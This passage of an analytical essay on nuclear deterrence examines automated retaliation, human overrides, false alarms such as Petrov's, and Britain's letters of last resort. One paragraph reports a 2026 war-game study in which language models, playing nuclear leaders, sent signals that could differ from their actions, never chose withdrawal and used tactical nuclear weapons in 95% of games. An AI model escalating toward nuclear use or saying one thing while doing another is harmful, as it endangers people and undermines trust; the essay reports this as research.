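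The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer. An MP might be fairly confident that the chance of Putin launching is about 39%, but think that the chance of an untried computer launching could be anywhere from 5% to 80%, even if her best guess is also 39%. She also can't bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a person accepts a limited loss to avoid a small chance of an unlimited one. But only the average chance matters in the deterrence inequality, so this explanation works only if people dislike unknown odds for their own sake. If they do, an attacker who is unsure whether anyone can cancel retaliation may be more cautious than his average estimate of $v$ implies.

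The MPs may instead have been thinking about their voters. Backing down is embarrassing, and an unprecedented nuclear computer is a better excuse than another threat from Putin. In that case, automation made backing down easier to defend to voters without making the threat more credible.

The result could also be due to chance. If automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. But the MPs answered three main questions, and this was the only one on which the automated and human-controlled threats differed significantly. If automation had no effect on any of the answers, and the answers were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong. The finding deserves some weight, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

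Unlike the public, the MPs did not think an automated system was significantly more likely to launch by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have had more faith in the testing a government would do before switching it on. This is a little worrying, since people less concerned about accidents may be more willing to adopt such a system.

### What the surveys leave open

Schwartz and Horowitz studied coercion rather than retaliation for a nuclear attack. In their scenario, Russia has invaded a neighbour and threatens to use nuclear weapons first if anyone interferes. A human leader has a strong reason not to carry out this threat, because NATO could retaliate, so automation could make it much more believable. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia itself would already be fairly believable because of anger and duty, so removing the human might add less. The survey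 results therefore may not apply to an American "dead hand", which its advocates propose as a way to ensure retaliation.

The respondents also had better information than a real government would, because they were supposed to be certain that the system existed and was on. Schwartz and Horowitz admit that states are unlikely to share the source code that would prove this, and that a government that gains from being believed has a reason to bluff. They think a claim of automation would be more plausible from a leader who is losing a war, or from an autocrat who is known to distrust his own officers. A government could also stake its reputation on the claim by announcing it publicly.

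They argue that the claim can have some effect without being fully believed. This is reasonable, but the effect would presumably be smaller. If people thought there was an even chance that the system was real, and their reaction shrank in proportion, the 12.3 points would fall to about six.

None of the surveys tested an override that the enemy knows about. They compared human launch authority with a machine that launches by itself. With an override, the machine launches unless an officer stops it, so an officer paralysed by doubt would let the launch happen, whereas his hesitation would prevent a launch that needed his order. The surveys therefore don't show whether people would find an automatic system with an override nearly as believable as one without, or see it as no different from ordinary human control.

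The two threats also differed in more than who made the decision. The automated version included an extra public announcement by Putin and an extra confirmation from the intelligence services. Both could have made him look more determined, regardless of what respondents thought about computers. A cleaner comparison would have had Putin make an equally formal public announcement that he was keeping the decision for himself.

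### War games and simulated crises

War games give people more time than surveys, which ask for an opinion after a few paragraphs of reading, and make them respond to events. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used war games to study what happens when one side can hack the other's nuclear command and control. The researchers asked whether the novelty of cyber weapons would make governments cautious, or whether a secret advantage would make a state overconfident enough to do something dangerous.

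The players included military officers, government officials and academics from several countries. Many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's command system during a crisis did so. In one version of the scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack.

Some experienced people, at least in a game, will act on the belief that an enemy may be unable to retaliate. However, most of the groups did not launch a nuclear attack, and the weakness they could exploit was technical. It lowered $r$, the chance that the means of retaliation survive, but did not change $v$. A planner may trust software that his own side has built and tested, but he has much less reason to trust a guess that an unknown officer will take pity on his country. An override might therefore tempt fewer people to attack than a cyber weapon that reduced the chance of retaliation by the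 same amount, but the games did not test this.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, replaced the human players with language models. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and revealed this only to the side whose action it had changed.

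Because signals were separate from actions, Payne could check how often each model's actions matched its signals. He found that high credibility on both sides sped up the conflict, so believable threats did not always make opponents more careful. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

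One plausible reason is that a believable threat can frighten an opponent into acting first. If each side is sure that the other will escalate, waiting looks dangerous to both. A state therefore may not always gain from being believed. But Payne measured credibility by whether players' actions matched their words over many turns, whereas a threat of retaliation has failed if anyone has to carry it out. The games also had no automatic retaliation and no officer who could cancel it.

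It is hard to know how much we can learn about people from the models' behaviour. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts, and he thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. The models were also very sensitive to framing. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. The simulations are better evidence about how these models might behave as advisers than about whether a general would attack a country that has an override.

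### How to test an override directly

A direct test would ask respondents to advise a government considering a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival. Researchers would randomly assign each respondent one of four descriptions of the rival's launch system. The descriptions would be equally long and equally well confirmed by intelligence, so that only the information about the system varied.

| Description of the rival's system | What it would help to show |
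|---|---|
| Launches automatically, and nobody can stop it | The baseline for the other three |
| Launches automatically unless the duty officer cancels within ten minutes | How much a known override reduces belief in retaliation |
| Launches only if the leader gives an order | Whether an override is more believable than ordinary human control |
| Launches automatically, with no mention of whether anyone can stop it | Whether people assume there is a hidden override |

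Half the respondents in each group would read that most of the rival's weapons would survive the strike, and the other half would read that very few would. If the deterrence inequality is right, the override should change more people's advice when few weapons would survive.

Respondents would first say whether they would advise an attack and how likely they thought retaliation was. They would then give the lowest and highest chances of retaliation they considered plausible, to test the idea that the MPs backed down because they were unsure. The researchers would then ask how likely the officer was to cancel after a real attack and after a false alarm. These questions would come last because asking them earlier might lead respondents to think of the officer as merciful.

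The test would need about 565 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups' average estimates of the chance of retaliation. This assumes that people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points. Finding out whether the override matters more when forces are vulnerable would take several times as many people.

Members of the public could fill those groups, but their views are weak evidence of what a government would do. A smaller version for officials is feasible. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and American and British policy officials answered questions about nuclear first use and retaliation. Retired officers with nuclear planning experience would be better still, and a war game could give them time to notice the override for themselves.

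The scenario would also have to give the attacker a strong motive, such as a war he is already losing. Otherwise almost everyone will advise against attacking, whichever description they read, and the override will look harmless even if it isn't.

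## Whether a person can stop false alarms without stopping real retaliation

An officer who can cancel a launch can make two kinds of error. He can fail to stop a launch caused by a false alarm, with probability $1-w$, or stop real retaliation, with probability $v$. An ideal officer would have $w=1$ and $v=0$, so an attacker would face the same chance of retaliation as if nobody could intervene. A state could tell its enemies about such an officer without losing deterrence, as long as they believed that $v$ was zero.

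An officer can fall well short of this and still be worth having. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years. A machine that launches on every alarm would start a war by mistake about once in ten years. An officer with $w=0.99$ cuts this to about once in a thousand years. Over fifty years, adding the officer reduces the chance of a mistaken war from almost certain to about 5%.

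Suppose that the same officer has a 30% chance of stopping real retaliation, and that the means of retaliation have a 90% chance of surviving a first strike. The attacker still faces a 63% chance of retaliation. If he would lose 1,000 from full retaliation, as in the earlier examples, this risk deters him unless he would gain more than 630 by attacking. Without the officer, the threshold would be 900.

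The state can't choose $w$ and $v$ separately, though. An officer who cancels every launch has $w=1$ and $v=1$, and one who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. To do better, an officer needs evidence that looks different in a real attack than in a false alarm. Suppose satellites report missiles, and he cancels the launch unless a ground radar also detects them. If the radar detects 95% of real attacks and mistakenly confirms 1% of false alarms, he cancels 99% of the launches prompted by false alarms and 5% of those prompted by real attacks, so $w=0.99$ and $v=0.05$.

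Better sensors can reduce only the part of $v$ that comes from doubt. If the officer also cancels, out of pity, about 26% of the launches that the radar has confirmed, $v$ rises to 0.3. These extra cancellations barely change $w$, since the radar has already exposed nearly all the false alarms.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

An officer deciding whether to believe an alarm should also consider how likely an attack was in the first place. Bayes' rule shows how. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack in a given year, $d$ the chance that the sensors detect it, and $f$ the expected number of false alarms in that year. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is roughly

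$$\frac{ad}{ad+f}.$$

If the chance of attack in a given year is 0.1%, and the sensors detect 95% of attacks and give an average of 0.1 false alarms a year, about 1% of alarms would be real. The share is this low even with good sensors because attacks are so much rarer than faults. If the chance of attack is 10%, as it might be in a year of crisis, about 49% of alarms would be real.

The chance of attack and the number of false alarms have to cover the same period. If the 10% chance of attack covers only a two-week crisis, there is much less time for a false alarm to occur, so an alarm is much more likely to be real. The table also includes the radar from the last example, assuming its errors are independent of the satellites'.

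| Chance of attack | Alarm alone | Radar also detects missiles | Radar detects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% in a quiet year | 1% | 47% | 0.05% |
| 10% in a tense year | 49% | 99% | 5% |
| 10% in a two-week crisis | 96% | Over 99.9% | 56% |

(The last row is probably too high, because false alarms may be more common in a crisis, when forces on both sides are more active.)

An officer who reasons this way will dismiss most alarms in quiet times and believe most of them in a crisis. In a crisis $v$ falls, which helps deterrence when it is most needed, but $w$ falls too. In quiet times he is a good safeguard against accidental war, but he would be reluctant to believe the sensors if an enemy attacked without warning.

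### False alarms in the American system

How often serious false alarms happen depends on what counts as serious. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, counted the conference calls that American command posts held over eighteen months to assess warning data.

| Type of call, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
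| Routine, about harmless events or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| About a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack conference, which brings in the president | 0 |

A machine that launched whenever officers called a threat assessment conference would have launched four times in this period. Blair says officers have called only a handful of these conferences in total, so the period was unusually bad, and one serious alarm in ten years is a reasonable round figure for the long run.

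The best-known early case came on 5 October 1960, when a radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, received signals that a massive Soviet attack was under way, with 99.9% certainty. Commonplace Facts (2025), a popular history blog and so a weak source, gives two reasons the officers were suspicious. The computer couldn't predict where the missiles would land, and it counted about a thousand of them when American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had four ready to fire.

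In the blog's account, a NORAD officer named Slemon then asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York at the United Nations, and a press article held by the National Security Archive also places him there. This was a good check because it did not depend on the radar. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes the warning as "quickly understood to be false", so there is little reason to think that a launch was close.

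On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and nothing in the numbers showed that it was false. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that it looked unmistakably like an all-out strike. Blair says that someone had left a training tape in a backup computer, which later took over from the main one. The National Security Archive thinks test software somehow crossed into the live system, and NORAD's commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault.

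Launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Most accounts say the president's airborne command post also took off, without the president, but someone who was on board has said it only taxied.

Satellite data provided the independent check. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes it had failed to confirm any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliating. Accounts differ on what the NORAD officers believed in the meantime. They later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. But according to a 2020 release from the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". NORAD had an obvious reason to reassure a senator, so its later account deserves some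 suspicion. If the officers did believe the display for a while, the satellite data did more than human judgement to prevent retaliation.

The false alarm on 3 June 1980 was easier to recognize. At about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A faulty 46-cent chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent to the other posts. The fault recurred three days later while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

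Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to nuclear war. The GAO, Congress's audit office, told a congressional committee in 1985 that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since a premature reaction might mean sending up bombers rather than launching missiles. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan objected that the outcome might have been worse if the same fault had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since only eleven weeks before the June alarm the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, which prompted one of the four threat assessment conferences.

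The senators also raised a problem about $v$ unrelated to mercy. There was "an air of confusion" even after the officers had decided the data were wrong, and the senators wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. An enemy that could cause false alarms might use them to make officers doubt a genuine warning.

One story from these years bears on whether people would retaliate if they believed an attack was real. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was at home one night when his military assistant, William Odom, called to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. By Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He didn't wake his wife, since he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president,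 Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, because it fits the time of the June alarm and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip would produce (though 250 is not). On either date, a senior official who thought he was about to die seems to have felt no urge to spare the other side. He was only one man, and the decision wasn't his, but his reaction suggests that $v$ may be low among people who are sure they are under attack.

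### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. According to Physics Today, he judged the alarm false mainly because a real American attack would have been a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar could have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so at first he had little to go on except the small number of missiles and his doubts about the system.

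The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the popular view that Petrov's decision prevented a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies. Medact's *The fallibility of nuclear deterrence* states that if he had passed on the alarm, nuclear war "would probably have followed". We know that the system raised a false alarm and that Petrov correctly told his superiors it was false, but these facts don't show whether they would otherwise have launched.

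Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's strategic forces, thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles in response to the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov received in 1983. He wrote on his site, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022), that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could not have held it back. At least three more levels of command had to assess it, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognized it as false. Even if they had all believed it, he says, they would at most have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

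Blair, unlike Podvig, writes that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch on warning. If he is right, the alarm was more dangerous than Podvig suggests. But several command centres would still have had to accept it while the radars showed nothing, so "probably" is too strong even then. Podvig also admits that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov didn't know either. It took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

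Petrov therefore didn't hold an override in the sense used here. He could advise his superiors that an alarm was false, which raises $w$, but he could not have stopped them from retaliating. If he had mistaken a real attack for a false alarm, his superiors could have discovered the mistake from the radar data and, soon afterwards, the explosions, so an adviser like him adds little to $v$.

The danger of the Norwegian rocket incident of 25 January 1995 is even more disputed. Scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian systems mistook it for a missile. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice didn't reach the radar operators. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. A former CIA official called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". President Boris Yeltsin said the next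 day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals.

The operators' one useful piece of evidence was the rocket's course, which showed within minutes that it was heading away from Russia. The small number of missiles was less reassuring than in 1983, because Russian officers had considered that a single submarine missile might explode high above the country to blind its radars before a larger attack.

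Yeltsin may never have had to decide whether to launch. A Russian general who was on duty told Blair that the alarm ended before anyone contacted the president, and that Yeltsin then re-enacted the event to look tough during the war in Chechnya. Podvig thinks the briefcase scene could plausibly have been staged, and rates the incident's danger at 3 out of 10. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes the alert did reach the briefcase but says it reportedly never reached the launch crews. A launch looks unlikely in all three accounts, and Yeltsin, the main source for the dramatic version, had a reason to exaggerate.

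### How much the record proves

A rule of thumb for spotting false alarms becomes less useful once an enemy knows it. If Soviet officers were known to dismiss attacks of five missiles, an attacker could begin with five, aimed at the leadership or the radars. So $v$ depends on how the attack looks to the officer, and an attacker can choose one that resembles a malfunction. Checks that use different kinds of sensor are harder to exploit, because the attacker would have to fool all of them at once.

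We also can't establish a figure like $w=0.99$ from the record. People dealt correctly with all five of the best-known cases (Thule, 1979, 1980, Petrov and the Norwegian rocket), but even if each had an independent 45% chance of ending in a launch, there would be about a 5% chance that all five ended safely. To show with the usual 95% confidence that $w$ is at least 0.99, we would need about 300 comparable false alarms without a failure. The 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 are about half that number, but most were much easier to dismiss than the November display.

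As for $v$, these cases contain no direct evidence at all, since none of them was a real attack.

### Whether praising Petrov weakens deterrence

Some people online object to praising Petrov because they think celebrating people who don't retaliate undermines mutually assured destruction. If a country treats such a person as a hero, its enemies may conclude that its other officers wouldn't retaliate either, and a desperate enemy might risk an attack.

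The usual reply is that people praise Petrov for reasoning well about evidence. He saw that a report of five missiles was more likely to be a malfunction than an American first strike, and that responding to it with missiles would start a war. One defender of the praise bets that he would have called for retaliation if the screen had shown hundreds of missiles. Nobody can know this, but the distinction between doubting an alarm and refusing to retaliate is sound, since Petrov is an example of a high $w$ and the objection is about a high $v$.

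Others go further and argue that whatever a country says in public, the people in charge should never launch. The objection does apply to this position, because it amounts to a plan to bluff, and an enemy can work out that a country has every reason to bluff. The objection also applies to Ron Rosenbaum's advice that nobody should ever turn a launch key. If a government honoured an officer for following that advice after a real attack, it would tell its enemies that $v$ was high.

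Petrov's own reasons may have included deterrence. If he expected the United States to answer a Soviet launch, then launching on a false alarm would have been suicidal, and he had a selfish reason to be careful as well as a humane one. (We don't know how much either mattered to him.)

I think the reply is right about Petrov, but the popular version of his story makes the objection seem stronger. An enemy who hears only that a man refused to start a nuclear war may wrongly expect mercy after a real attack. The full story gives very little reason to expect that, because the warning showed only five missiles and radar did not confirm them.

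### Waiting for proof

The safest way to avoid launching on a false alarm is to wait until warheads have exploded, because a faulty chip can produce a false radar report but can't destroy a city. According to Podvig, this was Soviet practice. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, also had sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Waiting brings $w$ close to 1 and removes the part of $v$ that comes from doubt.

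Waiting lowers $r$. Blair thinks neither superpower could risk waiting during the Cold War, because the first warheads might have cut off leaders from their forces. American governments have kept the option of launching promptly, and the National Security Archive (2019) notes that President Reagan, in a directive, treated launch on warning partly as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposes a compromise he calls "decide under attack". A president who was unsure about a warning could order retaliation at once, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. He would cancel the order if no warheads arrived, but it would stand if a real attack killed him. He could still launch immediately if he was certain the attack was real.

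| | Launch at once | Do nothing | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation | Perhaps no retaliation | Surviving forces retaliate |
| The alarm is false | War by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld had watched many exercises and thought a president would very likely be uncertain in the few minutes available. His proposal partly answers Blair's objection, because the order goes out while the command system is still working. Retaliation can then happen even if the leaders die, as long as enough weapons survive. Winnefeld would rely on submarines, bombers that had already taken off, and any land-based missiles left in their silos.

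Whether this strengthens deterrence depends on how much $r$ and $v$ each fall. In the example at the start of this section, an $r$ of 0.9 and a $v$ of 0.3 gave a 63% chance of retaliation. If a delay cut $v$ to 0.1, retaliation would be more likely than before as long as $r$ stayed above 0.7. A country with many submarines at sea might keep $r$ that high, but a country whose weapons all sat in a few known places would not.

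A delay might not reduce $v$ much either. If the president survives, he has hours to cancel a justified retaliation, and by then his anger may have faded, as Kahn expected. Winnefeld sees an advantage in letting a surviving president change the response in light of new information, but an attacker might see it as a chance of mercy. That chance is smaller if the attack also kills the president or cuts off his communications, because then nobody can cancel the order.

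The main danger Winnefeld acknowledges is a false alarm followed by a delayed order that nobody can cancel, because the command system has failed or the president is incapacitated and has no successor at hand. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the failures are independent. But he also warns that a cyberattack could produce a false warning. The same attack might block the cancellation, in which case the delay would only postpone a mistaken war by a few hours.

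## Whether the failsafe can be kept secret

An attacker can exploit an override only if he thinks there is one. A state might therefore have an officer who can stop launches on false alarms, but try to keep him secret from the enemy. The table shows the four possible cases. It assumes the officer from the last section, who stops 99% of launches on false alarms ($w$) and 30% of real retaliation ($v$). It also assumes the state's forces have a 90% chance of surviving a first strike ($r$).

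| Is there a failsafe? | Does the enemy believe in one? | Chance of retaliation the enemy expects | Real chance of retaliation | False alarms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $r(1-v)$ = 63% | $r(1-v)$ = 63% | 99% |
| Yes | No | $r$ = 90% | $r(1-v)$ = 63% | 99% |
| No | Yes | $r(1-v)$ = 63% | $r$ = 90% | None |
| No | No | $r$ = 90% | $r$ = 90% | None |

A secret failsafe looks like the best of these. The enemy faces the full threat, the officer catches nearly all the false alarms, and if deterrence fails anyway, he may spare millions of people. The worst is a failsafe that the enemy believes in but that doesn't exist, because it weakens the threat as much as a real one would and stops no errors.

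Something like a secret failsafe may have helped prevent a nuclear launch during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American warships were using practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought he was under attack and said he would prepare the torpedo, but a senior officer on board talked him out of it. The Americans didn't know about this officer, so his presence can't have made them bolder. But they didn't know about the torpedo either, so it wasn't deterring them in the first place. A state that relies on deterrence has to make its weapons known while hiding the person who can stop their use, which is harder than keeping both secret.

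### How a secret gets out

The imaginary officer's cancel button would be hard to hide, because engineers have to build it, technicians have to test it and officers have to practise using it. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it to the enemy, through carelessness, defection or a political quarrel, and that these chances are independent. If three people know, the secret has a 94% chance of lasting twenty years. If fifty people know, the chance is 37%, and if five hundred know, it is practically zero.

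A state could limit how many people know about the failsafe by training very few officers to cancel a launch and rarely rehearsing it. But officers who have hardly practised are more likely to freeze or press the wrong button during a false alarm, so secrecy may lower $w$.

Details of British nuclear procedure have become public without espionage. In 1996 the historian Peter Hennessy published one of the checks that a missile submarine's captain would make before opening his sealed orders. *World ends when you can't hear Naughtie* (Bevins, 1996) reported that the captain would try to pick up *Today*, a BBC morning radio programme, and would open the orders if he heard nothing for "a highly secret number of days". According to Smith's blog, journalists from the BBC's *Newsnight* discovered that captains could launch without the prime minister's authorization. Cabinet Office papers from June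 1983, now public, list the conditions under which a captain would have started opening letters, including four hours without any naval communications from Britain.

Such details can help an attacker. If he knew that captains listened for *Today*, he could in principle destroy the government and then broadcast old recordings of the programme to make captains think Britain had survived. This would be risky, since the radio was only one of several checks, but the procedure is safer if the enemy doesn't know all of them.

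Some secrets do last. President Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders went unpublished for more than twenty years, perhaps because so few people had read them.

A private decision is easier to keep secret than equipment. A leader who decides never to retaliate needs no engineers or rehearsals and doesn't have to tell anyone. The enemy has nothing to steal but can still guess what the leader has decided.

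### What an enemy can infer from silence

Suppose the secret never leaks. The enemy will probably still suspect that there is an override, because his own engineers would want one too.

Let $h$ be the enemy's estimate of the chance that a hidden override exists. If it does exist, he expects the officer to use it after a real attack with probability $v$. He then puts the chance of a veto at $hv$. If $h$ is 80% and $v$ is 30%, this comes to 24%. Announcing the override would raise it only to 30%.

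| What the enemy thinks | Chance of a veto | Chance of retaliation he expects | Gain needed to make an attack worthwhile, if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is certainly no override | 0% | 90% | 900 |
| There is probably a hidden override | 24% | 68% | 684 |
| There is an announced override | 30% | 63% | 630 |

In this example, announcing the failsafe would cause a loss of 27 percentage points, and secrecy prevents about five of them. Secrecy changes the outcome from war to peace only if the attacker's gain lies between 630 and 684. If he thinks his rivals are reckless or fanatical, $h$ will be lower and secrecy can prevent more of the loss.

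Economists who study disclosure have a more pessimistic argument. A state with no override would want its enemies to know and would tell them, so enemies should conclude that a state that says nothing has one. Similarly, if a car dealer won't say whether a car has been in an accident, buyers should conclude that it has.

This argument works best when honest claims are easy to check. Nobody can prove that a launch system has no hidden switch, so a state without an override gains little by claiming to have none. Its voters and allies might also be horrified to learn that nobody could stop the missiles. States with and without overrides therefore have reasons to keep quiet, so a state's silence barely changes the enemy's estimate of whether it has one.

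His guesses do harm only if they push the perceived chance of a veto past the limit set by the deterrence inequality. An estimate of 24% is far below the limits worked out earlier for a state with secure forces. But the limit is only 10% for the vulnerable state whose enemy weighs a gain of 45 against an expected loss of 50. If that state's officer has a 30% chance of stopping real retaliation, the state stays safe only while the enemy thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that the override exists. A state that badly needs to keep its override secret therefore depends on the enemy not having thought much about how people design such systems.

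### The letters of last resort

Britain says publicly that its prime minister has left orders for retaliation, but not what they are. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for the captain of each nuclear-armed submarine. The captain opens his letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen to make nuclear decisions.

Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes how a prime minister prepares these letters. The head of the armed forces visits the prime minister with several admirals and officials. They bring draft letters, which the prime minister can use or ignore, and a shredder for unused letters and notes. Each finished letter goes into a safe inside another safe on a submarine. When a new prime minister takes office, officials destroy the old letters without opening them.

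The government has never published the options, but scholars and journalists usually list four. The prime minister can order the captain to retaliate, order him not to, leave the decision to him, or tell him to put himself under an ally's command. Accounts differ on whether the ally is the United States, Canada or Australia. The Ministry of Defence confirmed in 2015 that the letters exist. Pashby (2026), in *Cabinet Office declines to share information it holds about PM’s nuke orders*, reports that the Cabinet Office admits holding information about the options but refuses to release it.

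Russian planners know all this, and the possible veto is public knowledge in Russia, the country Britain most wants to deter. Российская газета, the Russian government's newspaper, explained the letters to its readers on 20 July 2026, the day Andy Burnham became prime minister. *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026) mentions that, according to experts, a letter may contain an order not to use nuclear weapons.

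An attacker can estimate $v$ by considering each possible order in turn. The figures in this table are invented to show the method.

| Order in the letter | Chance that the letter contains it | Chance that the captain does not retaliate | Contribution to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 40% | 10% | 4 points |
| Do not retaliate | 20% | 95% | 19 points |
| Use your own judgement | 30% | 50% | 15 points |
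| Join an ally | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **43 points** |

A captain might disobey either order. If *Newsnight* was right that captains could launch without authorization, one of them could have retaliated against the prime minister's wishes. With a $v$ of 43% and an $r$ of 90%, the attacker faces about a 51% chance of retaliation. If full retaliation would do him 1,000 units of harm, he would have to gain more than 513 units for the attack to be worthwhile. On these figures, the letters leave Britain with a strong deterrent despite a large chance that nobody would retaliate.

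The letters also protect against false alarms, mainly by delaying a response. A faulty radar display can't cause the prime minister's death or take radio stations off the air for days. Submarines reportedly went on alert in 2004 when Radio 4, the station that carries *Today*, went off the air for fifteen minutes, but nobody opened a letter. Waiting has some of the benefits of the delayed response discussed in the last section. Britain can wait because its enemies are unlikely to find the submarine on patrol.

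An attacker can't be sure whose letter is on board. Naval Gazing (2026), a hobbyist's blog, records that Tony Blair was irritated in 1997 because one submarine had sailed just before he took office with a letter from his predecessor, John Major. An enemy who thought Blair was especially merciful or vengeful might have wrongly assumed that this submarine's letter reflected his character.

Leaving an enemy uncertain is an old idea in nuclear strategy. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, argues in a letter to Inference that Thomas Schelling recommended ambiguity about threats rather than pretending to be mad. American planners have sometimes gone further. In another letter to Inference (2018), the engineer Martin Hellman quotes a 1995 Strategic Command report that said it can help if some parts of the American command appear "potentially 'out of control'". The aim was to make enemies fear that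 the United States would retaliate even when retaliation seemed irrational. The ambiguity of the British letters is less frightening because they also leave open the possibility of mercy.

### What British leaders have said

Most former prime ministers have kept their decisions secret. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the exception. According to War History Online's *Letters of Last Resort*, he told a 1988 BBC documentary that he would have used nuclear weapons if he had felt it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. He had been out of office for nine years by then, so he no longer had a reason to bluff the Soviet Union on his own behalf.

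His answer was not entirely definite, because he didn't say when he would have "felt it necessary". He was more guarded in an interview with Hennessy, where he said he had never sat down and contemplated the decision, and would have done whatever was "appropriate". An enemy who had heard both answers would reasonably have thought that Callaghan would probably, but not certainly, retaliate.

Denis Healey, defence secretary from 1964 to 1970, gave the opposite answer. He was one of the people who might have had to decide whether to retaliate if Prime Minister Harold Wilson had been unavailable. In *The Human Button*, a BBC radio documentary broadcast in December 2008, he said he would not have retaliated, which Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) also reports. Farley (2008), reviewing the programme, reports that this applied even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain, and that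 Healey had to hide his view during exercises to keep his job.

Healey is milder in Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, where he says only that he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to using a nuclear weapon. He was 91 when the programme went out, and may have been surer by then of what he would have done than he was in the 1960s. But if he remembered correctly, Britain had a secret veto for nearly six years. The veto would have mattered only if the decision had reached him, so if there was a 10% chance of that after a Soviet attack, his private refusal added at most ten percentage points to $v$.

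Forces News also claims that three later prime ministers, Gordon Brown, Tony Blair and John Major, told the BBC that they had ruled out retaliation against civilians. The New Statesman found similar claims online but had trouble tracing them to an original source. Unless a recording turns up, it is safer not to count them as evidence about $v$.

Healey and Callaghan spoke long after leaving office, but Jeremy Corbyn answered the question while he was trying to become prime minister. Soon after his election as Labour leader in September 2015, he told the BBC that he would not use nuclear weapons. This can't have surprised foreign governments much, because he was a vice-chair of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

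When asked about this on television that November, General Nicholas Houghton, the head of the armed forces, said it would worry him if someone with such a view came to power, because deterrence depends on a credible willingness to use the weapons. He added that Britain was using its deterrent all the time by deterring people. Corbyn complained that a serving general should not take sides in a political argument.

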